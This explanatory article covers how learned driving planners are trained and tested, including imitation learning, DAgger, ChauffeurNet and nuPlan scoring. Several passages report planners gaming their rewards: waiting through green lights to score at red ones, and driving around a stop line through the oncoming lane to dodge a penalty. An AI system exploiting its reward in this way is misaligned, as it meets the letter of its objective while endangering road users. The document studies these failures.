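# Learned behaviour planners for self-driving cars: how their safety and human-likeness are tested, and where they fail

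## What a behaviour planner does and how it learns

A behaviour planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides whether the car waits, goes, overtakes, stops or changes lane. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers. Route planning picks the roads to the destination, behaviour planning chooses a manoeuvre that takes account of other road users, and trajectory planning works out the positions and speeds that carry out the manoeuvre. Learned planners often do the last two jobs in one step, so "planner" usually means the software that turns a description of the scene, or raw sensor data, into the path and speed the car should follow. A trajectory is a sequence of positions over the next few seconds, either planned or recorded. The ego vehicle is the one that the system under test is driving.

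### One left turn, step by step

A car is waiting to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. Its light is green but there is no green arrow, so it must give way to oncoming traffic. A pedestrian is also crossing the street it will enter. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) catalogued 21 behaviours that an automated vehicle needs, and chose this one as the most complex urban behaviour that requires steering and speed control at once.

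The first step is perception, in which the software uses cameras, and in many cars also radar and lidar (laser ranging), to build a picture of the scene: one oncoming car 40 metres away, another at 70 metres, the pedestrian, the lane edges and the green light. The next step, prediction, estimates where everyone will be. At 50 km/h, the first car reaches the junction in about three seconds and the second in about five. If the ego vehicle needs four seconds to clear the junction, it cannot go before the first car or between the two, so the sensible behaviour decision is to wait for both.

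An oncoming driver may slow down to let the self-driving car through. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests this case in simulation, with oncoming cars that sometimes yield and sometimes hold their speed. One comparison planner ended up in deadlock with the oncoming car, and another waited unnecessarily. Before committing to go, the proposed planner probes whether the other car will yield. It had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs.

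The planner then turns the decision into a trajectory in which the car rolls forward, waits, and turns left. The control system converts that trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes this division between planning and control. The cycle repeats with new sensor data long before the car has finished the turn.

### Where the planner sits

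In a modular stack, a separate component does each of these jobs and passes the next one a readable result, such as boxes around objects or forecast paths. An end-to-end system learns the whole chain from sensor data to driving plan together. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Engineers can debug a modular stack part by part, but each part has its own target, such as drawing accurate boxes, regardless of how much a given box matters to the drive. Errors also compound from one part to the next. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner can't account for them. Joint training tunes every part towards the final plan. An end-to-end system can still have recognisable modules. UniAD, a widely used research model from 2023, has modules for tracking, mapping and forecasting, and a learned planner that takes their internal features as input.

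Companies disagree about how far to take end-to-end learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, and quotes an executive of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, as saying that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. The companies' systems probably differ less than this disagreement suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, which other software can check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes the same point, disputing the popular view that Waymo's system is mostly hand-written rules.

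When a self-driving car crashes, it can be hard to tell whether its perception or its planner was at fault. To separate the two, Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, froze UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner with hand-written ones. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so those crashes can be attributed to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether perception or planning was at fault.

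### Four ways of building a planner

The traditional way is to write down what makes a trajectory good and let a computer search for one. In a simplified version of the problem that Hu and colleagues set out, the planner solves

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{t} c(x_t,u_t)\quad\text{such that}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)\ \text{and}\ x_t\in F$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's state at step $t$ (position, heading, speed), $u_t$ is the steering and acceleration, $f$ is the physics of the car, and $F$ is the space clear of obstacles. The designer must supply every term in the cost function $c$, including those for comfort, progress and distance to other road users, and the weights that trade them off.

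In one of Look's planners, a decision to yield can result from such a search. The planner keeps the path of the turn fixed and draws a grid of distance along that path against time. It blocks every cell in which the ego vehicle would come too close to the forecast position of another car, then looks for the speed profile with the lowest penalty through the open cells. The ego vehicle yields if this profile passes after the blocked cells and goes first if it passes before them.

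An engineer can read a planner like this and find out why it waited. It also drives better than its reputation suggests. Nine of the sixteen that Look built scored above UniAD's learned planner in HUGSIM, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. But it depends heavily on its forecasts. These did not anticipate cars that steered straight at the ego vehicle, and against such cars the best planner brought no improvement. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) add in *CaRL* that complicated situations need special rules, and they doubt that anyone can write enough of them to cover the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together occur regularly.

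Imitation learning replaces the hand-written cost with examples. The designer supplies recordings of human or other expert drivers and a loss, a measure of how far the planner's output lies from what the expert did. Training then solves, in the notation of *Sequence of Expert* (2025),

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(\pi(a\mid s),a)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the planner, $\mathcal{D}$ the recordings, $s$ a situation, $a$ the expert's action and $\ell$ the loss. For the left turn, that means thousands of recorded left turns and a network that adjusts until its planned positions lie close to the human ones. Nobody has to define good driving, which is the attraction.

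Learning by imitating recorded human driving also has weaknesses. A plain distance loss penalises driving half a metre too close to the kerb as much as driving half a metre too close to a pedestrian. The network can also learn to rely on the wrong cue, which Chen and colleagues call causal confusion. For example, it may learn to keep waiting because cars that are waiting in the recordings mostly continue to wait. It can copy people's bad habits too, as *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) points out. Finally, small errors can carry the car into situations that no demonstration covers. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it encounters in use.

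In reinforcement learning the planner learns by trial and error, almost always in a simulator, because it has to crash many times on the way. The designer supplies the simulator and a reward $r$, and training maximises the expected total over a drive, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\big]$. Jaeger and colleagues use about the simplest reward that works:

$$r_t = RC_t\cdot\prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the share of the route that the car covers in this time step. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser fault, such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car earns no reward for the rest of the route, and $T$ is an extra penalty applied at that point. Their planner is "privileged", meaning that the simulator gives it the exact positions of all objects, so it needs no perception.

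The reward is kept this simple because planners can learn unintended ways to score highly. Under an older and more elaborate reward, Jaeger and colleagues saw planners learn to wait at green lights. Standing still at a red light counted as driving at the ideal speed, and red phases were long, so a planner got a high reward by sitting through the green to catch the next red.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of one planner control many or all of the vehicles in the simulation. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners this way on a map of Tartu in Estonia, and one of them went through 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Their reward had terms for reaching waypoints, hitting vehicles, hitting the road edge, crossing a red light's stop line, harsh acceleration, distance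 from the lane centre, alignment with the lane and continuing to move. Some cars still got past red lights by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. The researchers also say they have no general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, which a reward for yielding would need. Even a planner that does not exploit gaps in its reward may drive in ways that people cannot understand or coordinate with, a risk that *SPACeR* (2025) raises for self-play in particular.

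Most recent planners combine these methods. *AXE* by Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describes a typical one, entered in a simulated driving challenge. The network scores 8,192 fixed candidate trajectories and picks one. It first learned from recorded drives, using an imitation loss and simulator-made labels for collisions, staying on the road and progress. Reinforcement learning in simulation then adjusted a small add-on of about half a million parameters while the original 48.3 million stayed frozen. A hand-designed gate penalises candidates that leave the road or overlap a detected object. It resembles a safety filter, a separate component that checks a proposed plan and blocks or replaces it if it breaks a limit. However, this gate uses the same perception as the planner, so both can miss an object that perception fails to detect. The developers also warn that the car can proceed through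 a red light, because the planner's training labels don't include the state of the traffic light.

Vision-language-action models, a newer family, are driving models built on a network already trained on images and text, so they can also describe or reason about the scene in words. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single systems, in which the pretrained network outputs the driving action itself, from dual systems, in which it gives slow, general guidance to a fast conventional planner. Waymo uses a dual system. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the language model can signal that the car should take another route. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), such a model can't drive the car by itself, because it responds too slowly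 and judges space too poorly.

### Open loop, closed loop and the traffic in between

In an open-loop test, a plan is scored against recorded data and has no effect on what happens next. Suppose a human driver waited for two oncoming cars to pass and then turned. The tester shows the planner the scene just before this and measures how far its planned position is from the human's actual position one, two and three seconds later. A plan to cut in front of the second car only increases the measured distance. In a closed-loop test, a simulator or a real car carries out the plan, and the planner must deal with the results, such as being in the way after creeping too far into the junction.

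The two kinds of test can rank planners differently. In Look's study, the hand-written planner with the lowest error on recorded drives was an average of 0.735 metres off the human path. Another averaged 0.871 metres off but drove clearly better in HUGSIM, scoring 41.8 against 34.9.

In closed-loop simulation, the other cars can either replay a recording or react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle creeps out too far, a replayed oncoming car drives straight into it, while a reactive one brakes. Waymo calls this kind of replay open-loop simulation. Reactive traffic usually follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each car's acceleration from its own speed, its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Such traffic is cooperative and predictable, and a planner can come to rely on that behaviour. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested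 a self-play planner in 1,000 busy scenarios. The planner scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars running a self-play policy like its own, 46.7 among Intelligent Driver Model cars and 38.8 among replayed human drivers, although replayed cars are harder on any planner that departs from the recording.

Rare, or "long-tail", situations are hard even to count. Lim and colleagues sorted driving clips into 240 types by the car's motion and the objects nearby, and noted that a construction detour, a school bus unloading and an ambulance ahead can all fall into the same type.

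### Three separate questions

For a planner, driving well can mean avoiding crashes, obeying the law, or driving as people do. Shinde and colleagues distinguish between safety, legal compliance, and norms such as courtesy and predictability, which the law does not always require.

A planner can avoid crashes while ignoring traffic law. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which two cars would collide if neither slowed, one on a main road and one behind a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59 per cent of them the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the planner, its behaviour changed in only one case. Both cars ran the same planner, and a human driver on the main road might not give way.

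It can also avoid crashes and drive like nobody on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. When another car cut in, Autoware never collided, yet its first response was ultra-conservative, the most cautious of five grades, in 79 per cent of cases. Nor did caution always buy safety. In unprotected left turns the system was ultra-conservative in 66 per cent of cases before the paths crossed, and still collided in 2.6 per cent. (These tests treat the whole system as a black box, so they do not single out its planner.)

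Human-like driving can also be illegal. Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the intersection is empty, and a planner that imitates them faithfully will break the law too. Obeying the law doesn't guarantee safety either, since a car that keeps lawfully to its lane while another steers at it may still crash.

### Why a learned planner is hard to guarantee

A guarantee covers every situation the car might meet, including those nobody tested. With a hand-written planner, an engineer can at least point to the line of code that forbids passing within a metre of a pedestrian, and argue that the search never returns a plan that violates it, provided perception has found the pedestrian. A network has no such line. Whatever *AXE*'s planner has learned about yielding is spread over 48.3 million parameters, none of which stands for yielding. Small networks are hard to inspect too. The Tartu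 planners have about 600,000 parameters each, very few by current standards, yet to find out whether one of them had learned to respond to stop signs, the researchers had to watch recordings of 117 violations.

Learned planners also lack a specification of safety. An imitation loss does not define it, and a reward covers only the few events that the designer thought to penalise. The Tartu cars avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, so a proof that a car never incurs that penalty would have been true of them. Hu and colleagues report in their review of motion planning that developers therefore often use learned methods only to choose the manoeuvre and keep a conventional planner as a safeguard. Waymo checks its learned driver's plans with a separate validation layer.

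Planners are hard to test because crashes are rare. By the figures Liu and colleagues use, human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles, so a few thousand crash-free miles are almost no evidence of whether a planner is better or worse than a person. Liu and colleagues therefore make dangerous encounters far more common in simulation, then correct the statistics to account for the change. With this method, they estimate that Autoware crashes at about 1,000 times the human rate.

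## ChauffeurNet: why copying good driving does not teach recovery

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo trained a planner to imitate about 60 days of continuous human driving. When a car was parked at the side of a narrow street, the planner could get stuck behind it or hit it, although there was room to steer around it. The system is now outdated, but the paper shows piece by piece what imitation lacked, and planners still fail for the same reasons.

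### The planner and its data

ChauffeurNet's input is a stack of pictures showing the scene from above, each covering 80 by 80 metres. A separate perception system detects the objects and software then draws the pictures, so the network receives no camera images. The pictures show the lanes, kerbs, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits, intended route and ego vehicle, as well as boxes for the other road users over the past second. Another picture shows where the ego vehicle has been in the last eight seconds as a trail of dots. The network uses these pictures to produce ten future positions for the ego vehicle, 0.2 seconds apart, each with a heading and a speed.

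The training data contained either 26 or 30 million examples (the paper gives both figures), none of which included a collision. Good drivers also stay close to the middle of their lane, so the network had few examples of how to return there.

### What the researchers added

Bansal and colleagues made up the missing situations. They took a recorded stretch of driving, kept its start and end, shifted the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the result. The car is now out of place at the midpoint, and the rest of the path leads back to where the human went. They discarded paths that curved too sharply to drive, but kept those that hit another car or left the road. They gave each made-up example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve.

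A path that hits something is only useful if training penalises it. The researchers therefore added a collision loss:

$$\ell_{\text{hit}}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_{i,k}\,o_{i,k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels in the picture, and $b_{i,k}$ is the network's estimate of the probability that the ego vehicle covers pixel $i$ at future step $k$. $o_{i,k}$ is 1 if another road user is there at that step and 0 if not, so any overlap raises the loss. A similar loss penalises overlap with ground that is not road. Without the perturbed paths, the collision loss would soon have almost no effect, because a network that roughly copies careful drivers rarely predicts an overlap.

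They also used dropout, which here means randomly removing an input or a loss during training. In half of the examples, they removed the trail of past positions to stop the network from simply extending its own past motion. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, so the network learned from only the added losses in those cases.

The researchers compared five versions in closed-loop simulation, all of them with past-motion dropout. All five coped with stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. Harder tests, each with 20 variations of speed and position, separated them:

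| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a shifted start before a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hit the car about half the time, sometimes got stuck behind it | Never recovered |
| With perturbed paths | Hit the car about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds (half of the runs) |
| With perturbed paths and added losses | Hit the car about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds (half of the runs) |
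| The same, with half the weight on imitation | Hit the car about half the time | Always recovered |
| The same losses, with imitation dropout | Hit the car in 10% of runs | Always recovered |

The perturbed paths taught the network to recover, at least at lower speeds, but did not help it avoid the parked car. Avoiding the car required both the collision loss and examples in which the network did not have to imitate anybody. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, since the fastest starts left too little time to steer around the car. Behind a slow-moving car, several versions braked to a standstill and stayed there. The final version twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road, and the version with half the weight on imitation did better. That difference of two runs in 20 is weak evidence, but the change from never recovering to always recovering is stronger evidence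 that the perturbed paths helped.

On 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only version of ChauffeurNet stayed closer to the human path than the final version did, although it drove far worse.

Waymo also let the final version drive a real car. Bansal and colleagues report that it handled stop signs and turns as it had in simulation. They provide videos but no counts of miles or interventions. They concede that the model could not yet fully compete with conventional planning. It could not handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, and in rare situations it was sometimes too aggressive.

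### How a small error grows

A planner can copy its teacher almost perfectly and still never recover from a shifted start. Ross and Bagnell had proved a result in 2010 that explains why, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\epsilon T^2$$

$J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over a drive of $T$ steps, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert encountered.

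The square comes from multiplying two factors of $T$. On each of the $T$ steps, the learner has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake. That mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, where a low $\epsilon$ doesn't guarantee good driving. In the worst case, the car then incurs the maximum penalty on every remaining step, and there can be nearly $T$ of them.

At ChauffeurNet's step length, $T=100$ is 20 seconds of driving. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the expected extra cost over that time would be $0.001\times100=0.1$ if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened. The bound allows $0.001\times100^2=10$, a hundred times as much. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. The bound is somewhat loose in this example, since a car that never recovered from its first mistake would spend about five of its 100 steps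 in trouble on average.

The proof assumes that each step has a cost of at most 1 and nothing about the learner's ability to recover. In some problems the total cost does grow with the square of $T$, but in driving it often grows more slowly. A car ten centimetres off its usual line has nearly the same view as before and will probably steer back. Ross and colleagues have a second bound for such cases, $u\epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, $u$ is at most 5 and the extra cost is at most 0.5. However, this bound requires $\epsilon$ to hold in the situations that the learner itself gets into, and ordinary imitation never measures it there.

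Some cloned planners do recover. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes one trained on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving by an autopilot. It drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the road after large deviations, although its training data included no demonstrations of recovery. However, there was no other traffic. The training runs also started from slightly varied positions, which might explain the result, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

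### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect training data where the learner actually goes. They call it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert drives, and a first planner trains on the recording.
2. That planner drives, and the system records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
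4. The answers join all the earlier data, and a new planner trains on the whole set.
5. The cycle repeats, and at the end the researchers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the car could fall off the track. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve a driver trained by ordinary imitation, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to correct a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its driver never fell off.

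On a public road, step 2 means letting a half-trained planner drift towards the kerb. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner gets into. A person could label recordings afterwards instead, but *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that the need for manual labels limits how far the method can scale. ChauffeurNet's perturbed paths avoid both problems because software generates both the mistake and the correction. However, they only cover mistakes of the kind and size the designers chose, while DAgger collects the mistakes the planner actually makes.

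### When a planner copies its own past

Besides drift, imitators are prone to causal confusion, which means relying on a wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a camera image that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the recorded braking very well from that light. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian.

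The car's past motion gives the same kind of clue. In a recording, a car slowing for a stop sign has usually been slowing for a while. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network may therefore learn to stop only when its past motion shows it already slowing. Driving on its own, such a network would never start to slow and would drive past the sign. They used past-motion dropout to prevent this. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. Its proposed solution worked on simulated control tasks with exact measurements, but brought no significant gain when the input was images.

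De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the planner's own past positions as an input improved its predictions of unseen expert driving. But when it drove, the planner got only a little over half as far as it did without that input, and its collision figure was nearly twice as high (6.49 against 3.38, with a wide spread).

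The best-known case is a car that stops and never starts again. Suppose a recording at ten frames a second shows a car waiting 30 seconds at a red light. The rule "if you are standing still, stay still" is right in about 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only when the light changes. A planner that learns this rule scores very well on the recording, but the first time it stops in traffic, it stays stopped because its speed is zero.

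Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called this the inertia problem and measured it in the CARLA simulator. They trained planners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated expert, and counted the runs that failed after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds with no throttle applied. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. On most tests the best planner was one trained on 10 hours, probably because the extra hours mostly repeated common situations.

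Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well reduced the problem, because it forced the network to use visual cues for when to move or stop. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still stayed stationary for no reason.

### A benchmark that changes the goal and keeps the past

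If a planner mainly extends its past motion, it should do badly when the same past must lead to a different goal. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a benchmark to test this from Waymo's public recordings. They started with 3,888 scenes in which the ego vehicle was moving. For each scene, they kept the first second of driving and searched the map for other places the vehicle could reach by going straight, turning or changing lane, at the same distance as the original goal. This gave about 9,096 scenes. A run counts as complete if the vehicle gets within two metres of its goal, and as stuck if it stays on the road and hits nothing but doesn't get that close.

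The researchers tested MTR, a motion predictor trained by imitation that outputs six candidate trajectories. It completed 51 per cent of runs on the original scenes, but 21 per cent on the larger set when it followed its most probable candidate. Even when the researchers picked the candidate that came nearest to the goal, it completed only 31 per cent and got stuck in 45 per cent.

This fits the copycat explanation, but other causes could also explain it. A car that approaches a junction at the speed for going straight is badly placed to turn, whatever its planner has learned. MTR also does not plan towards a given goal, so there may have been no suitable candidate to pick.

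Zhou and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and for reaching the goal, and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and jerky driving. The combined planner used MTR's learned features and also took the goal as an input. It completed 50 per cent of runs and got stuck in only 1 per cent, but collisions rose from 16 to 22 per cent, and departures from the road from 9 to 27 per cent. The earlier planner could not drive these routes safely either, but its collision and off-road rates were lower because it often stood still.

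### Adding a penalty for crashing

Waymo had tried the same combination on far more data three years earlier. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their planner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward over a drive, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second rewards the planner for giving high probability to what the human did, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The reward $R$ only penalises coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, or leaving the road. The planner has to learn everything else about driving from the human data. Where that data is sparse, the planner can still learn from the reward.

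To find the thin places, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again in simulation. They tested on the hardest 1 per cent by this measure as well as on ordinary segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road. These are the results for planners trained on the hardest tenth of the data, where every method did best:

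| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the planner drives in the simulator during training and learns to make its whole drives resemble human ones. The paper's headline result is that the combined planner failed 38 per cent less often than this stronger baseline on the hardest segments. Over all segments, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined planner and got further. The reward therefore helped where crashes were likely, but on ordinary roads it mostly made the car slower. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the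 lost distance with little harm to safety.

The kinds of failure changed too. They sorted 40 failures from each of the two best methods. With the reward, small side-on scrapes fell from 16 to 8, and departures from the road fell from 8 to 2. However, collisions after moving into another lane rose from 0 to 7, because the reward did not cover lanes or traffic rules. Collisions in which another car hit the ego vehicle after the ego vehicle left the human's path rose from 6 to 15. All the other traffic replayed its recorded movements without reacting, so some of those cars would have braked in reality.

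### Training on the planner's own driving

DAgger requires letting a partly trained planner drive and make mistakes, which simulators have since made harmless. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the many methods that refine a planner after it has learned by imitation. Some train it further with a teacher's labels, comparisons between better and worse trajectories, or rewards. Others leave the network unchanged and select among its outputs while it drives. They trace the labelling of situations that the planner itself reached back to DAgger.

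The effect of the training method is clearest when the network stays the same. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz (2026) trained one small network in two ways and tested it in nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded city driving. In traffic that reacted to the car, the network scored 32 out of 100 when trained by plain imitation. It scored 87 when it was trained by driving in simulation and earning reward for staying close to the human's position and speed. That gap probably overstates the benefit of the second method, because when the researchers applied it to networks adapted from three published planners, scores rose by only 1 to 5 points over the originals.

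Canevaro and colleagues' results also bear on the copycat problem. An earlier imitation planner lost nearly ten points when it received its own speed and steering as inputs, but DriveMLP does better with them. The researchers suggest that a planner that experiences the consequences of its own actions during training learns how to interpret its speed and stops using it as a shortcut.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) found a clear case of compounding error. After imitation training, one planner's speed was off by 0.64 metres per second, and the car repeated the error every time it replanned. Rewarding better trajectories on recorded scenes raised the open-loop score but did not correct the error. When the car's state followed the planner's own actions during training, the error almost disappeared and the success rate rose from 78 to 95 per cent.

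In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DAgger itself, with software as the expert. They let openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, drive in 3D reconstructions of real streets. Whenever it strayed, a program with access to the map computed a smooth path back. The original openpilot model scored zero in 247 of 433 test scenes because it caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the route. Training on human recordings, which also taught it to follow a route, cut this to 91, and training on corrections to its own mistakes cut it to 35. The researchers had tuned their method on these scenes, but the planner also came third on a hidden test in an international challenge.

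The planner learned only to steer. The teacher gave no instruction to slow down, and a set of rules still limits the planner's speed behind other cars. Without that limit, the number of zero scores rose from 35 to 103, and 76 of the 103 were front collisions.

A reward can only strengthen behaviour that a planner tries when practising on its own driving, and Yang and colleagues stress that planners trained by imitation stay close to the demonstrations. If none of the sampled trajectories goes around the parked car, the planner will not learn to pass it. A planner can also exploit its reward by raising an easy part of a combined score without driving better overall. Few of these methods have run on real vehicles, and the vehicles, sensors and measures differ too much to compare the results.

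## The 2023 nuPlan challenge: matching human trajectories versus driving well

A planner can match human trajectories closely and still drive badly, as ChauffeurNet's imitation-only version did. The 2023 nuPlan challenge, a public contest, showed the same problem in other planners. Twenty-five teams entered, and a planner that drove by hand-written rules won. The challenge scored planners both on matching human trajectories and on driving in simulation. The most common scores were 80 to 85 out of 100 for matching and 65 to 70 for driving.

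### nuPlan's recordings and scores

nuPlan is a dataset and simulator from the driverless-taxi company Motional. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, without night driving or heavy rain. Software labelled the other road users afterwards, and inferred the state of the traffic lights from whether cars were moving. A planner in the challenge receives these labels and a detailed map instead of camera images, so perception errors in the car cannot explain a low score.

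The developers sorted the recordings into 73 types of scenario and used 14 of them in the challenge, including starting a left turn, changing lane and waiting for a pedestrian. Each test lasts 15 seconds and can produce three scores:

- The open-loop score compares the planned trajectory with the human's over the next eight seconds.
- The first closed-loop score comes from letting the planner drive while all other road users replay their recorded movements.
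- The second closed-loop score comes from reactive traffic, in which other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording.

Both closed-loop scores use the same formula:

$$\text{score}=\prod_i m_i\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers $m_i$ cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. A serious failure on any of them sets the score to zero. The terms $s_j$ are time to collision (weight 5), progress compared with the human (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that otherwise drives perfectly but covers only 60 per cent of the human's distance gets $(5+5\times0.6+4+2)/16$, or 87.5 out of 100, while one that keeps pace with the human but causes a collision with another vehicle gets zero. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge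 that this formula favours cautious driving and does not distinguish driving that merely obeys the rules from driving that resembles a person's.

### What displacement error leaves out

The open-loop score combines errors in heading with displacement error, the distance between where the planner would put the car and where the human actually was. The average displacement error over $T$ points in time is

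$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the planned position and $y_t$ the human's.

Average displacement error can favour a plan that crashes over one that doesn't, because it measures only the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Suppose a street has two lanes in the same direction, and a parked car sticks out into the right-hand one. The human driver passes it with 30 centimetres to spare. One plan runs parallel to the human's path but two metres further left, in the empty lane. Another runs half a metre further right and hits the parked car. Their average displacement errors are 2 metres and 0.5 metres, so the plan that crashes has a quarter of the error of the safe one.

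Differences in speed cause a similar problem. A plan that is 1 metre per second slower than the human driver ends up 8 metres behind after eight seconds, but may still be safe.

### PDM-Closed, step by step

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built the winning entry around a planner called PDM-Closed, which has no learned parts. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule from 2000 that sets the acceleration as

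$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. The designer chooses the maximum acceleration $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. If the gap shrinks to half the safety margin, the last term subtracts $4a$. If $a$ is 1 metre per second squared, the car then brakes at at least 3 metres per second squared.

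PDM-Closed works as follows:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line. It does this once, at the start.
2. It forecasts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It applies the car-following rule with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, and three sideways positions: on the centre line and one metre to either side. This gives 15 proposals, each four seconds long.
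4. It simulates how the car would actually follow each proposal, including the errors of the steering and speed controller.
5. It scores the simulated drives for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, with a formula much like nuPlan's own.
6. It picks the best one. If even that would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

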